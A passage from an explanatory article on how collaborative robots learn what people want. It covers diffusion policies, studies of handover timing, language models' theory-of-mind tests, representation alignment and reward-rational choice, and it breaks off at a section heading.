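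Many of these models generate movements by diffusion, a method first used for generating images. This gets around a problem with averages. If half of the demonstrations take the mug to the left of the laptop and half to the right, a network trained to predict the average path would send it straight over the top. In diffusion training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk $A_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ (not the error rate from before) to get a corrupted chunk $A_k$, where $k$ says how heavy the corruption is. The network has to guess the noise, and training minimises

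$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(A_k, k, c) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess and $c$ stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's posture. In use, the robot starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean chunk is left. Different starting noise can lead to the left path or the right one, but rarely to something in between. Some models use a close relative of this method called flow matching.

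The formula has no term for the person. The person can influence the robot's movements only if they appear in the camera images and attending to the person improves the guesses.

### Building blocks, a chair and a radio

Xu and colleagues tested in June 2026 whether this is enough for a robot that has to fit in with somebody else's work. They write $o$ for the robot's observation, $l$ for the instruction, $a$ for its action and $z_h$ for the person's hidden intent. The policy is then

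$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o, l) = \int \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l, z_h)\; p(z_h \mid o, l)\; dz_h.$$

The first factor in the integral is what the robot does for a given intent, and the second is how probable that intent is, given what the robot can see. Suppose that in scenes like the current one, the person goes on to assemble the back of the chair 70% of the time and the seat 30% of the time. If the robot in the demonstrations always brought the matching screwdriver, a policy that has learned the data well will bring the screwdriver for the back in 70% of such scenes.

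This equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any policy that reproduces its demonstrations accurately, so it doesn't show that some part of the network estimates $p(z_h \mid o,l)$. The goal-based robots of the previous section can plan by comparing the consequences of bringing the wrong screwdriver with those of waiting a moment longer, but a robot that copies demonstrations will wait only if the demonstrators waited in similar scenes.

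The researchers used three tasks:

- In the block task, the person and the robot each place four blocks in a frame. The robot has to match the colour of the person's block, except that after a purple block it may choose red or blue.
- The chair task is the one described earlier. At the end, the robot also takes the screwdrivers back.
- Assembling a radio takes about five and a half minutes. The robot hands over eight parts, passes tools back and forth, and places two pieces by itself.

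They used 100 demonstrations per task to fine-tune the pretrained model from *π0.5* (2025) and to train a diffusion model that had no earlier training on robot tasks. Each model did ten runs of the block and chair tasks with a new collaborator.

On the blocks, the diffusion model completed 95% of the steps in 120 seconds and needed about two resets per run, while π0.5 completed all of them in 71 seconds without a reset. The gap was much larger on the chair, where π0.5 completed 100% of the steps in about two minutes and the diffusion model completed 50%. The collaborator could start with either the seat or the back, and the diffusion model only ever succeeded in one of these orders, although the training data contained both equally. It also made about six wrong choices per run, such as picking up the wrong screwdriver.

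Given the same 100 demonstrations, one network learned to respond to the person's choice and the other did not. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which is plausible, but the two models also have different architectures.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations of the radio task and ran each version five times. With 20 demonstrations, the robot made no errors in handling objects by itself, but it needed up to 60 to learn to hand things over reliably. The researchers suspect that handovers took more demonstrations because the pretraining data contained no collaboration with people. Sixty demonstrations of this length come to five and a half hours of recording, with two people present throughout.

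I think this result supports both sides. An afternoon of recording is little work compared with designing an intent module. But the part of the task that involved the person took three times as much data as the rest, and Dragan expects an assumption about people's goals to reduce the data needed. Each policy also learned only one task. The training method carried over from the chair to the radio, but nobody tested whether anything a policy had learned about people would carry over too.

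### What the demonstrations leave out

In effect, the network learned from a human operator's judgments about what the collaborator needed. During the demonstrations, the operator steered the robot arm with a hand controller while the collaborator assembled the object. The operator decided which tool the collaborator needed next and when to offer it.

A robot can learn from data without a separate model of the person as long as the cameras show what the operator was responding to. Xu and colleagues report that the robot in their tasks could infer the person's intent from a single observation. An outstretched hand means "give me the tool", and a half-attached seat shows which bolts come next. Xu and colleagues leave tasks that require remembering earlier events to future work. On the desk with the mug, a single image shows a laptop and its owner but not whether this owner is concerned about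 the laptop. The evidence for that might be a push the owner gave the robot on an earlier day.

An operator who relies on information the robot's cameras don't show would be a bad teacher. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined learners that copy an expert without seeing the full state, in tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Behaviour cloning fell further behind the expert as the tasks got longer, even after adjusting for their length. Earlier work on similar tasks had found little of this effect when learners could in principle match the expert exactly. The paper tentatively concludes that compounding error may come mainly from misspecification, where the learner cannot match the expert, and less from having too few examples. If so, recording more demonstrations of the same kind would not fix it.

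### Handing over too early

The chair-building robot's early handovers have a cause that Xu and colleagues call action leakage.

Their models predicted actions in chunks of 16, at ten actions per second, so each chunk covers 1.6 seconds. If the robot in a demonstration holds a screwdriver and waits ten seconds for the person to reach out, that gives 100 observations of waiting. For the first 85, the network must learn a chunk that contains only waiting. Each of the last 15 chunks runs past the moment when the person reaches out, so it ends with the start of the handover. The images for those 15 look like the other 85, with the person's hands still busy. The network therefore learns to start the handover occasionally in scenes like this.

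Once the arm has moved a little, it may be in a position where the robot never waited in the demonstrations, and from there the policy tends to finish the handover. The robot can reduce the risk by carrying out only the first few actions of each chunk before looking again. In the example, only three of the 100 chunks contain any movement within their first four actions. But looking more often makes the robot's motion jerkier, and it doesn't remove the bad chunks.

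Chunks were originally used to solve the opposite problem, in which the robot stops and never moves again. Xu and colleagues explain that demonstrators sometimes pause, and a policy that chooses one action at a time can then freeze forever because every moment of the pause looks like the one before. With chunks, the policy can learn to pause for a fixed number of steps and then move. This works if the robot is alone, but with a partner, the length of the pause should depend on the partner.

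Their fix leaves the trained network alone and changes how the robot picks from its output. They first search the demonstrations for places where the arm tended to wait. When the robot is near one of these places, it generates 16 candidate chunks together and gives each a score $r$, which is high if the chunk ends close to the waiting place. While the candidates are still forming out of noise, the robot repeatedly discards low-scoring ones and duplicates high-scoring ones, which approximates sampling from

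$$\pi_{\text{tilt}}(a \mid c) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\, e^{\lambda r(a)}.$$

This is the same exponential weighting as in the noisy-rational choice rule, applied to the robot's own plans. The researchers set $\lambda = 2$, so a candidate with a score of 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with a score of 0. The robot then takes the top-scoring candidate. If at least one candidate ends near the waiting place, the robot also pulls its movement strongly back towards that place, so in practice it leaves only when hardly any candidates end there. When the person does reach out, nearly all the candidates move towards the hand, and the robot goes. The researchers warn that if the pull is too strong, the robot might never leave.

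To test this, they had the robot hold a tool beside an idle collaborator for five minutes, eight times for each setting. When the robot carried out all 16 actions of every chunk, it averaged 2.8 unwanted handovers without steering and none with it. Steering also slowed its response to a real request in the radio task from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

The robot still has no model of the person after this fix. The researchers added a list of places where waiting is sensible and a preference for staying there. A designer who favours explicit models might have added an estimate of whether the person is ready. That might have worked as well or better, but the study didn't include one.

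### Sixteen people and a radio

Xu and colleagues then had 16 people, 14 of whom had little experience with robots, build the radio twice, once with each of two versions of the robot. The cautious version carried out four actions before looking again, and the steered version carried out twelve. Without the steering, carrying out twelve would have caused premature handovers. In a small check on this task, the unsteered robot made about seven in five minutes.

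Everyone finished the radio with both robots. Eleven people preferred the steered robot, which they described as smoother and faster, while the other five found the cautious robot more accurate. The measurements were consistent with both descriptions. The steered robot took significantly less time and needed fewer resets, but it made more small mistakes, such as having to grasp a part again. It also bumped people's hands eight times in total, compared with once for the cautious robot (an average of 0.5 collisions per session against 0.06).

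Most of the collisions were light touches, and nobody complained about them in the interviews. The researchers blame the longer chunks, since a robot that looks less often reacts later to a moving hand. They also found that most collisions happened when people held out a hand higher than the demonstrators had, near the edge of the camera's view, which is ordinary distribution shift. But for safety, the robot needs to know where the hand will be regardless of its training data, so a separate hand predictor might be worth having here even if the robot never needs one to choose the right tool.

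The questionnaires showed no significant differences between the two versions. Both scored in the bottom half of typical usability ratings, which the researchers attributed to the robots failing roughly once per session. They treat the study as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. Both robots were end-to-end networks, so the study can't show whether either would outperform a well-made system with an intent module.

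### Do pretrained models already contain a model of people?

If pretraining on web data helps a robot respond to people, the reason may be that web text describes what people want, how they react and why. A network trained on this text may already have a usable model of human behaviour, in which case nobody needs to build a separate one.

Zhang and Soh tested this in 2023 with two language models, a version of GPT-3.5 and the smaller FLAN-T5. They asked the models to predict how people would answer three kinds of question: whether a robot's action would be appropriate in a room with people in it, how much someone would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail, and why people in short stories behave as they do. Neither model was trained specifically for the tests. GPT-3.5 did about as well as purpose-built predictors on the first two kinds and better on the third, where it was wrong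 28% of the time, compared with 34% for the specialised model.

The errors were concentrated in cases that depended on physical space. Zhang and Soh chose 56 scenes in which a robot vacuuming or mopping would clearly invade somebody's personal space, and asked both models directly whether it would. Both were wrong all 56 times. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 got 15 right. In one answer it correctly stated that the nearest person was 0.53 metres away and that the robot would work within two metres, but still concluded that the person had no cause for concern.

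They also used GPT-3.5 inside a planner. A robot offered to pass dirty utensils to a person, who could accept each one or fetch it themselves. The robot could handle everything except the knife, which it would always drop, but the participants didn't know that. A robot using GPT-3.5's predictions of their trust fumbled the scissors on purpose, so that people would be warier by the time it got to the knife. Only 9 of 32 people let this robot pass the knife, compared with 21 of 33 for a robot that ignored trust. For safety, the participants watched videos of the robot instead of interacting with it in person.

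Some participants reasoned in ways that the language model had missed. Five of them had fetched the egg whisk themselves, so the robot predicted that they wouldn't trust it with the knife either. When it offered the knife, all five accepted. They said the knife had a handle like that of the spatula, which the robot had passed without trouble, whereas the whisk looked harder to hold. These people were judging by shape, but the model of the person had only the objects' names.

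Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, were more sceptical. They described 20 situations in which a person watches a robot, and asked GPT-4 how the robot's behaviour would look to that person. In one example, a robot has to carry a block to a location on its left or its right. It picks up the block and takes one step to the left, and GPT-4 is asked whether the observer could tell where it is going. GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 human participants.

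The researchers then added a sentence to each description saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, and added "can't say" to the possible answers. "Can't say" was now always the right answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. When 20 people saw a video in which the robot was blurred out, 15 chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it couldn't see the robot in the blurred video, but still got the question about the observer wrong.

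Verma and colleagues conclude that language models lack a theory of mind. One of their arguments, that GPT-4 kept changing its answer when they asked the same question ten times, is weak because they had set the randomness of its output to the maximum. The test with the hidden robot is better evidence because it suggests that GPT-4 had matched people's answers without tracking what the observer could see.

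Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The studies still show that a model can pass one test of understanding people and fail another that seems to need the same knowledge.

### Right answers and right actions

A robot that helps people has to hand them the right object at the right time, but it doesn't have to answer questions about them. A system can have either ability without the other. π0.5 learned to bring the correct screwdriver without ever having to state what the person intended. A language model might correctly say that someone wants their phone but be unable to help pick it up.

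In *IntentionVLA*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) noticed that vision-language-action models often lose much of their general understanding when developers train them only to produce movements. The earlier model π0 picked up a rag when told "I want to call my friend". They therefore taught their own model to work out what the person means before moving.

The first stage of training used GPT-4o to write step-by-step explanations of what a user's request implied, and combined these with the positions of the gripper and the target object. Each explanation was also reduced to a short phrase, such as "move forward right to phone". A vision-language model with seven billion parameters learned to produce all of this. The second stage froze that model and trained only the parts that generate movements. When the robot is used, it generates the short phrase in about 0.2 seconds, then a chunk of actions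 that depends on the phrase. By the definition used here, the phrase is an explicit representation of what the person wants, although it does not describe how people make decisions.

They compared it with three other models on six office tasks, with ten attempts at each. Every task had a direct instruction ("Put the phone on the charger") and an indirect one ("My phone is out of battery"). Of the three other models, CogACT and π0 produce actions directly, while ECoT writes out long chains of reasoning first. All of them had indirect instructions in their training data.

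| Model | Success with direct instructions | Success with indirect instructions | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 41.7% | 6.7% | 35.0 |
| π0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| ECoT | 21.7% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| IntentionVLA | 48.3% | 45.0% | 3.3 |

The last column is the most informative because it roughly separates understanding the request from carrying it out. The two models that reason explicitly performed almost as well when they had to infer what the person wanted as when they were told directly. CogACT was the second best at following direct instructions but lost nearly all of that performance when it had to infer the request. Even the best model failed at more than half of the direct instructions, so most of its failures probably didn't come from misreading people.

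ECoT's results also show that a robot can fail by taking too long to reach the right answer. In a further test, people held out a real hand for the phone. ECoT needed 3.4 seconds to produce each set of movements, and it succeeded in two of ten attempts when the hand stayed still and in none when it moved. IntentionVLA took 0.7 seconds and succeeded four times with the still hand and three times with the moving one. π0 was the fastest, at 0.08 seconds, but grasped the wrong object every time.

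To see which part of the training mattered, Chen and colleagues removed the explanations of intent from the first stage. Success on indirect instructions fell from 27 of 60 attempts (45%) to 17 (28%). Removing the short phrases had the same effect. The drop could be partly luck, and the researchers didn't test π0.5, the model that did so well at chair-building. But in this experiment, including indirect instructions in the training data wasn't enough by itself, and telling the network what they meant seems to have helped.

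Other researchers have brought back some model of the person, in different ways. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model with an extra output that predicts the position of the collaborator's hand. *GazeVLA* (2026) describes one that infers an intention before it acts. In *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) kept the older structure, with a separate module that tracks the probability of each thing the operator might want. They propose using pretrained models to rule out objects and places that don't fit the operator's stated mission. The robot takes over only when the module's combined estimate passes a threshold, and it adjusts if the operator's intent changes.

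## The view that robots should represent what the person cares about

Goal-based robots and end-to-end networks can both fail on the desk because their representations don't match the person's. A robot that infers reward weights can't learn to protect the laptop if it has no laptop feature. A network that copies demonstrations receives images of the laptop, but it may learn to swerve in response to a desk lamp that happened to stand nearby in every recording. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and argue that this mismatch, called representation misalignment, explains many such failures. They want researchers to work on it directly, in addition to teaching robots tasks.

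Bobu and Peng had earlier summed up the practical side as "divide and conquer". The person first teaches the robot what matters, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup, and then teaches the task itself. They separate the two because demonstrations show how to do a task, so the robot can only guess from them what mattered. The robot can also reuse what it learns in the first step. If it can tell how close its hand is to a laptop, it can use this when it wipes the desk, or when it works for an owner who doesn't mind the risk.

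The view leaves open how the robot learns the task in the second step. It can use noisy rationality, plain imitation or anything else.

### What imitation and reward learning both assume

The person gets observations $o_H$, and the robot gets different ones, $o_R$. Write $\phi_H(o_H)$ for the person's task representation and $\phi_R(o_R)$ for the robot's.

A person who demonstrates a task chooses actions based on $\phi_H(o_H)$, and an imitation learner fits a policy that chooses the same actions based on $\phi_R(o_R)$. This works only if $\phi_R(o_R)$ contains whatever the person was responding to, or at least enough to work it out. Reward learning has the same problem, because the person judges behaviour by a reward defined on $\phi_H(o_H)$, while the robot interprets the person's demonstrations and pushes as evidence about a reward defined on $\phi_R(o_R)$.

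Suppose the owner demonstrates on four desks, taking the 1.0-metre detour on the two with a laptop in the way and the straight 0.8-metre path on the two empty ones. The robot represents only path length and tilt, and the mug stays upright throughout, so the robot can't tell the four desks apart. An imitation learner that fits the data well will take the detour half the time on every desk, with or without a laptop. A reward learner that uses the noisy-rational rule needs a weight on path length that makes the owner equally likely to choose either path. The only such weight is zero, which means that the owner doesn't mind long routes.

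The owner in this example was perfectly consistent and does mind long routes. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

### Four requirements and a score

Bobu and colleagues list four things a good robot representation should do:

1. It should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person, so that the robot can express the person's true reward.
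2. It should leave out aspects that don't matter.
3. It should take people as little time and effort as possible to teach.
4. People should be able to understand it.

In a familiar example, a cleaning robot whose only feature is the amount of dust it collects breaks the first requirement, because it can get the best score by dumping the dust on the floor and sweeping it up again. The desk lamp breaks the second. The two requirements conflict if one representation has to serve many tasks, because a feature essential for one task will be irrelevant to others. Bobu and Peng suggest that the robot could activate only some of its features for each task, perhaps with the person pointing out which.

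To compare representations, Bobu and colleagues combine the requirements into one alignment score:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \big\lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first part of the formula covers the first requirement. It adds up, over the possible situations $s$, the squared errors of the best matrix $F$ for translating the robot's representation into an estimate of the person's. The second part adds $\lambda$ for each dimension of the robot's representation, which covers the second requirement. The third requirement is the reason for allowing only linear translations, since the robot would need many more labelled examples from the person to learn a complicated one. The fourth requirement has no separate term. A robot that can translate its representation into the person's terms can show them examples labelled with the translation,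 although it may need words or pictures to make the labels understandable.

Suppose the person represents tilt and laptop distance, each as 0 or 1. There are three states, with the values (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A robot that represents only tilt has the values 0, 1 and 1. It recovers tilt perfectly but has to estimate laptop distance as a multiple of tilt. The best multiple is ½, which gives estimates of 0, ½ and ½ when the true values are 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors are 1, ¼ and ¼, which total 1.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty for the robot's single dimension is 0.1, so it scores −1.6.

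| The robot represents | Squared error | Dimensions | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt only | 1.5 | 1 | −1.6 | −1.5001 |
| Tilt and laptop distance | 0 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Both, plus 17 irrelevant dimensions | 0 | 19 | −1.9 | −0.0019 |

The robot with exactly the right features always ranks first here. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ determines whether missing the laptop feature is worse than having 17 useless dimensions. At $\lambda = 0.1$, having the useless dimensions is worse. The order reverses when $19\lambda$ is less than $1.5 + \lambda$, which happens when $\lambda$ is below about 0.083.

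Bobu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.0001$ when they rescored data from two earlier experiments. In the example, that gives the missing laptop feature the same penalty as 15,000 irrelevant dimensions. There is a case for such a low value, because no number of demonstrations can make up for a feature the robot cannot represent. But counting dimensions is a crude way to measure the harm from irrelevant ones. Seventeen dimensions of random sensor noise get 17 times the penalty of one that tracks the desk lamp, even though the lamp dimension could do more harm because the lamp always appeared next to the laptop.

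### Who has to do the work

Bobu and colleagues sort robot representations into four families. They conclude that better structure improves alignment but always requires more human effort, and the families differ in where that effort goes.

The simplest option is to use raw observations, as end-to-end systems do. If the cameras can see everything relevant, no information is missing, but the robot has to find the laptop among thousands of pixels. Designers therefore put their effort into collecting data. According to the review, a robot can need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well across a wide range of conditions. Pretraining reduces this number, and the chair-building robot used 100 demonstrations. But designers who pretrain on a set of related tasks have to choose tasks similar to the ones future owners will want.

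With a feature set, most of the work comes before the robot learns the task. Somebody has to think of each feature, such as distance from a laptop, and define it by writing a formula or training a small network on labelled examples. The robot can then learn a preference from little data, and people can read the list of features. But the list may leave something out or include too much.

A learned embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the observations. Unlike the entries in a feature set, these numbers don't have to stand for anything a person would recognise. Designers often train the network on a substitute task that needs no human labels, such as reconstructing the camera image or predicting what will happen after a movement. This requires no work from the owner, but the designer has to find a task that makes the network keep the right information. A network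 that reconstructs images of the desk might store the wood grain in detail but lose the angle of the mug. People can supervise the embedding directly, which usually improves alignment, but they then have to do much of the work.

Graphs store objects and the relations between them, such as the mug being on top of the table. Related structures break a task into subtasks or record which variables influence which. People can easily inspect a graph and ask why the robot did something. However, they have to build and maintain it, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of objects. Leaving the laptop out of a graph also causes the same problem as leaving it out of a feature set.

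Few experiments have measured these differences, and none of those in the review included graphs. Tucker and colleagues found that embeddings trained with human task data could be up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In the two experiments that Bobu and colleagues rescored, well-taught features and embeddings also did better than raw observations, though poor teaching could remove the advantage. They compared each robot with a known list of one to four features, which isn't available for a robot in someone's home.

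### Nobody can look up what the owner represents

A robot could ask its owner to label situations, but Bobu and Peng note that people are notoriously imprecise when they have to give numbers. Cognitive scientists usually infer representations from behaviour instead. Muttenthaler and colleagues, including Bobu and Peng, describe several ways to do this. Researchers can ask people which of several objects are most alike, have them adjust a picture or sound with a slider, or have them reproduce something from memory repeatedly until their own biases dominate the result. Researchers have used these methods to learn how people represent faces, rhythms and melodies. But the methods require many judgements, and a robot's owner is unlikely to sit through them.

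What a person cares about may also depend on when the robot asks. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that representations in the brain change with attention, repetition and context, while the usual methods of comparing representations treat them as fixed. For example, an owner who has just paid for a laptop repair may watch every cup on the desk, but stop noticing the cups a month later.

The scores also depend on the choice of test situations. If the example had only two states, (0, 0) and (1, 1), instead of three, the robot with tilt alone could recover both values perfectly. It would score −0.1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and beat the robot with both features, which would still score −0.2. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn more generally that narrow data can make two systems look more alike than they are.

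The linear map is a further assumption, which Bobu and colleagues justify with experimental work in which linear maps served well as a stand-in for simple ones. But a robot that stores the positions of the mug and laptop as coordinates has enough information to calculate the distance between them. That calculation isn't linear, so the robot is scored as if much of the information were missing. The formula also has no constant term, so adding a dimension that always equals 1 to the tilt-only robot's representation raises its score from −1.6 to −0.7, although the robot has learned nothing about the laptop.

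Muttenthaler and colleagues object that squared error treats large differences as more important than small ones, regardless of what the system uses them for. A few degrees of tilt might determine whether a full mug spills, yet add almost nothing to the error if distance from the laptop varies much more.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to find the representation with the best score. They defend the formula as a common standard for judging methods and as a way to bring in ideas from other areas of machine learning, such as information compression. The formula can serve both purposes even if no robot ever calculates it. The case for teaching representations to robots doesn't depend on this formula.

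### Does a better match mean better behaviour?

The owner wants the laptop kept dry and may not care how the robot represents it. Muttenthaler and colleagues state that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour. Two sorting programs, for example, can put a list in the same order by completely different methods. And even if two robots both represented the laptop perfectly, one could still move the mug over it because it put the wrong weight on avoiding the laptop.

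Evidence from outside robotics is mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that more accurate image-recognition networks often agree less with human judgements of similarity. They also cite a study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths in which the most and least human-like networks both learned well from a few examples, and those in between did worst. If robots followed the same pattern, a small improvement in alignment could make a badly misaligned robot worse at learning. But some vision networks learned better from few examples after researchers adjusted them to match human judgements.

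Muttenthaler and colleagues reply that a system's initial representation limits what it will learn to do, so improving the match is one useful tool among several. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that misalignment explains many failures of robot learning. In the four-desk example, the robot's representation had to distinguish desks with laptops from desks without them before the robot could behave correctly, but it didn't have to represent laptops the way the owner does.

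Sometimes the robot should represent things that the person doesn't. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that can see a useful tool hidden from the person, or that knows a way to use a tool that the person has never learned. They suggest that the robot should then teach the person, so that the two share a representation. Until the person has learned about the tool, however, the alignment score penalizes the robot's extra knowledge.

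### Whether larger datasets would be enough

Supporters of end-to-end learning could accept that misalignment is a problem but expect it to shrink as datasets grow. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this expectation on robot policies trained with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. In simulation, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

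Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection was put together. It combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, and little overlap between them. Suppose two laboratories pool their recordings and have no camera angles or tasks in common. If each laboratory filmed one task from one angle, the angle gives away the task, and the network can ignore the instruction. The researchers measure this dependence as

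$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two laboratories, measured as entropy in bits. If there is no variety, the result is 1, meaning that the angle determines the task. If each laboratory uses four angles and four tasks equally often and in every combination, $C$ is 8 and the dependence falls to one third.

Varying camera angles helps only if it breaks the link between angle and task. In one simulation, researchers raised the number of angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. A small vision-language-action model's success rate on new combinations of angle and task dropped to zero.

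They also trained π0 on a real arm, with one object filmed from one angle and a second object from another. When they swapped the angles, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong instruction. Adding recordings of a third object from both angles raised success on the swapped combinations to 75%, and the robot stopped using the angle as a shortcut.

So the right data can correct a misaligned representation without anyone adding an explicit feature. But Xing and colleagues chose those recordings because they already knew that the object mattered and the camera angle didn't. People still had to supply that knowledge through the design of the dataset.

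Camera angle is also an easy case because it is irrelevant to almost everyone, so a single well-designed dataset can serve all owners. But owners differ over whether the laptop matters. Bobu and colleagues argue that no amount of data guarantees that the dataset will represent the person the robot ends up working for.

### Correcting the representation in words

Much of the early work on aligning robots' representations used hand-defined features or simple inputs such as the positions of objects. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) extended the idea to camera images, using people's preferences to adjust the robot's visual representation. This partly answers the objection that the approach works only when someone has already reduced the scene to a list of features or object positions.

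*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from an MIT lab, returns to explicit features but lets the owner change them by talking. Besides missing and irrelevant features, it identifies another fault, features at the wrong level of generality, which the four requirements don't list separately. For example, an owner who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" probably also wants the phone to stay dry.

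The system, called FLEX, passes the owner's words to a language model, which can edit the robot's features in three ways, in a fixed order. It adds a feature if the existing ones don't cover the complaint, broadens features that are too specific, and removes irrelevant ones. For the complaint about the laptop, it could add distance from the laptop, broaden this to distance from any electronic device, and remove a feature about a wooden bowl. The language model also writes the code that calculates each new feature. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations, using noisy rationality.

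The researchers tested FLEX on seven kinds of misalignment in a simulated grid. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole feature set at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so dividing the task into three edits seems to have helped.

Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than two methods that could each make only one kind of edit. But the researchers had told participants which preference to teach, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and a language model could easily guess these preferences. The researchers say FLEX relies on the model's common sense and fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. It also ignores any information about weights in a correction,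 so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't directly change how strongly the robot avoids the laptop.

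## How demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and words teach a task

A robot with the right features still has to learn how much weight its owner puts on each. The owner of the mug could teach this by guiding the arm around the laptop, pushing the arm aside, picking the better of two paths, or saying "keep away from the laptop". Researchers mostly developed methods for one kind of cue at a time. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed a single way to interpret all these cues, which they call reward-rational choice.

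### A choice among things the person could have done

The robot treats each cue as an option that the person picked from a choice set, which contains everything the person could have done. Besides this set, the robot needs a mapping from each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward function scores paths and can't directly score a sentence or a shove. The noisy-rational rule then gives the probability of each option, based on the average reward of the paths it stands for.

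| Cue | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shown any possible path | The path itself |
| Push | Moved the arm by any amount in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Comparison | Picked either of two paths | The path itself |
| Spoken instruction | Given any instruction the robot can interpret | All the paths that fit the words, each equally likely |
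| Switching off | Pressed the switch or done nothing | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned path |

Comparisons are the simplest case because the robot shows the person both options. For two paths $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the rule becomes

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]}}$$

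This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. In the first mug example, if a reliable owner says they prefer the detour, the robot can rule out every $w$ below 0.67, but the answer doesn't help it choose among the higher values.

A demonstration usually rules out more than a comparison does, because the person preferred the demonstrated path to every other path. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug and a goal. If someone compares two paths that both reach the goal, their answer can show that they want the robot to stay off the rug, but not that they want it to reach the goal. A demonstration shows both, since the person could have gone somewhere else. A push is about as informative as a demonstration about the rug, but it doesn't show whether the person wants the robot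 to reach the goal, because every path the push could produce still ends there.

However, the robot has to guess the choice set for a demonstration or a push, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to learn the wrong reward. For example, a seated owner may be able to push the arm sideways but not lift it. A robot that assumes the owner could have lifted it will conclude that they prefer the mug to stay low.

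### Instructions, switches and an untouched carpet

The choice set makes the biggest difference for language. Suppose the owner says "Don't go over the laptop". The robot could obey by taking the detour or by never moving. It considers two explanations. Either the owner wants the mug, so the detour is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, or the owner wants the robot to stay put, and the values are reversed. The instruction fits both behaviours, so its average reward is 0.5 under either explanation, and the robot can't tell from the words alone which explanation is right.

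But the owner could have said "Don't move". That instruction is worth 0 to an owner who wants the mug and 1 to an owner who wants the robot to stay put. At $\beta = 2$, the first owner would say "Don't go over the laptop" 73% of the time and the second 27%. If the robot started with even odds, hearing "Don't go over the laptop" raises its probability that the owner wants the mug to 73%. Researchers call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their approach reproduces a standard linguistic model of it. The robot still has to work out which paths fit which words, which is often harder.

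Switching the robot off works like a comparison, because it shows that the owner would rather have the arm freeze where it is than complete its plan. This is strong evidence against the plan as a whole, but it doesn't identify which part was wrong.

The meaning of praise or scolding also depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner for doing better or worse than they expected. The researchers therefore treat a scolding as a preference for the path the person expected over the one the robot took. Even the state of a room can be a cue to what people want. If a carpet lies between the robot and its goal and nobody has ever walked on it, people have probably been going around it on purpose.

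Because every cue has the same form, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the cues are independent once the reward is fixed. Each kind of cue can have its own $\beta$, since someone might be clumsy at pushing the arm but reliable at comparing paths. In a case study with an arm that had to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table, Jeon and colleagues started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A designer first supplied weights that worked in two training scenes, but many of the remaining candidates led to different behaviours in two new scenes. After one improved path and one comparison, all the remaining candidates led to the right behaviour in all four scenes. The case study assumed that the person teaching the robot never made mistakes.

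The person's choice of cue may also be informative. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm probably sees a bigger problem than a slightly wrong angle. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with the same rule.

All of this requires the robot to have candidate rewards to choose between, so *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* lists the approach among those that need prior information about the tasks a person might want done. It describes the alternative as finding the best path by reinforcement learning (trial and error), which is awkward when a person is standing next to the arm.

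### From a push to new weights

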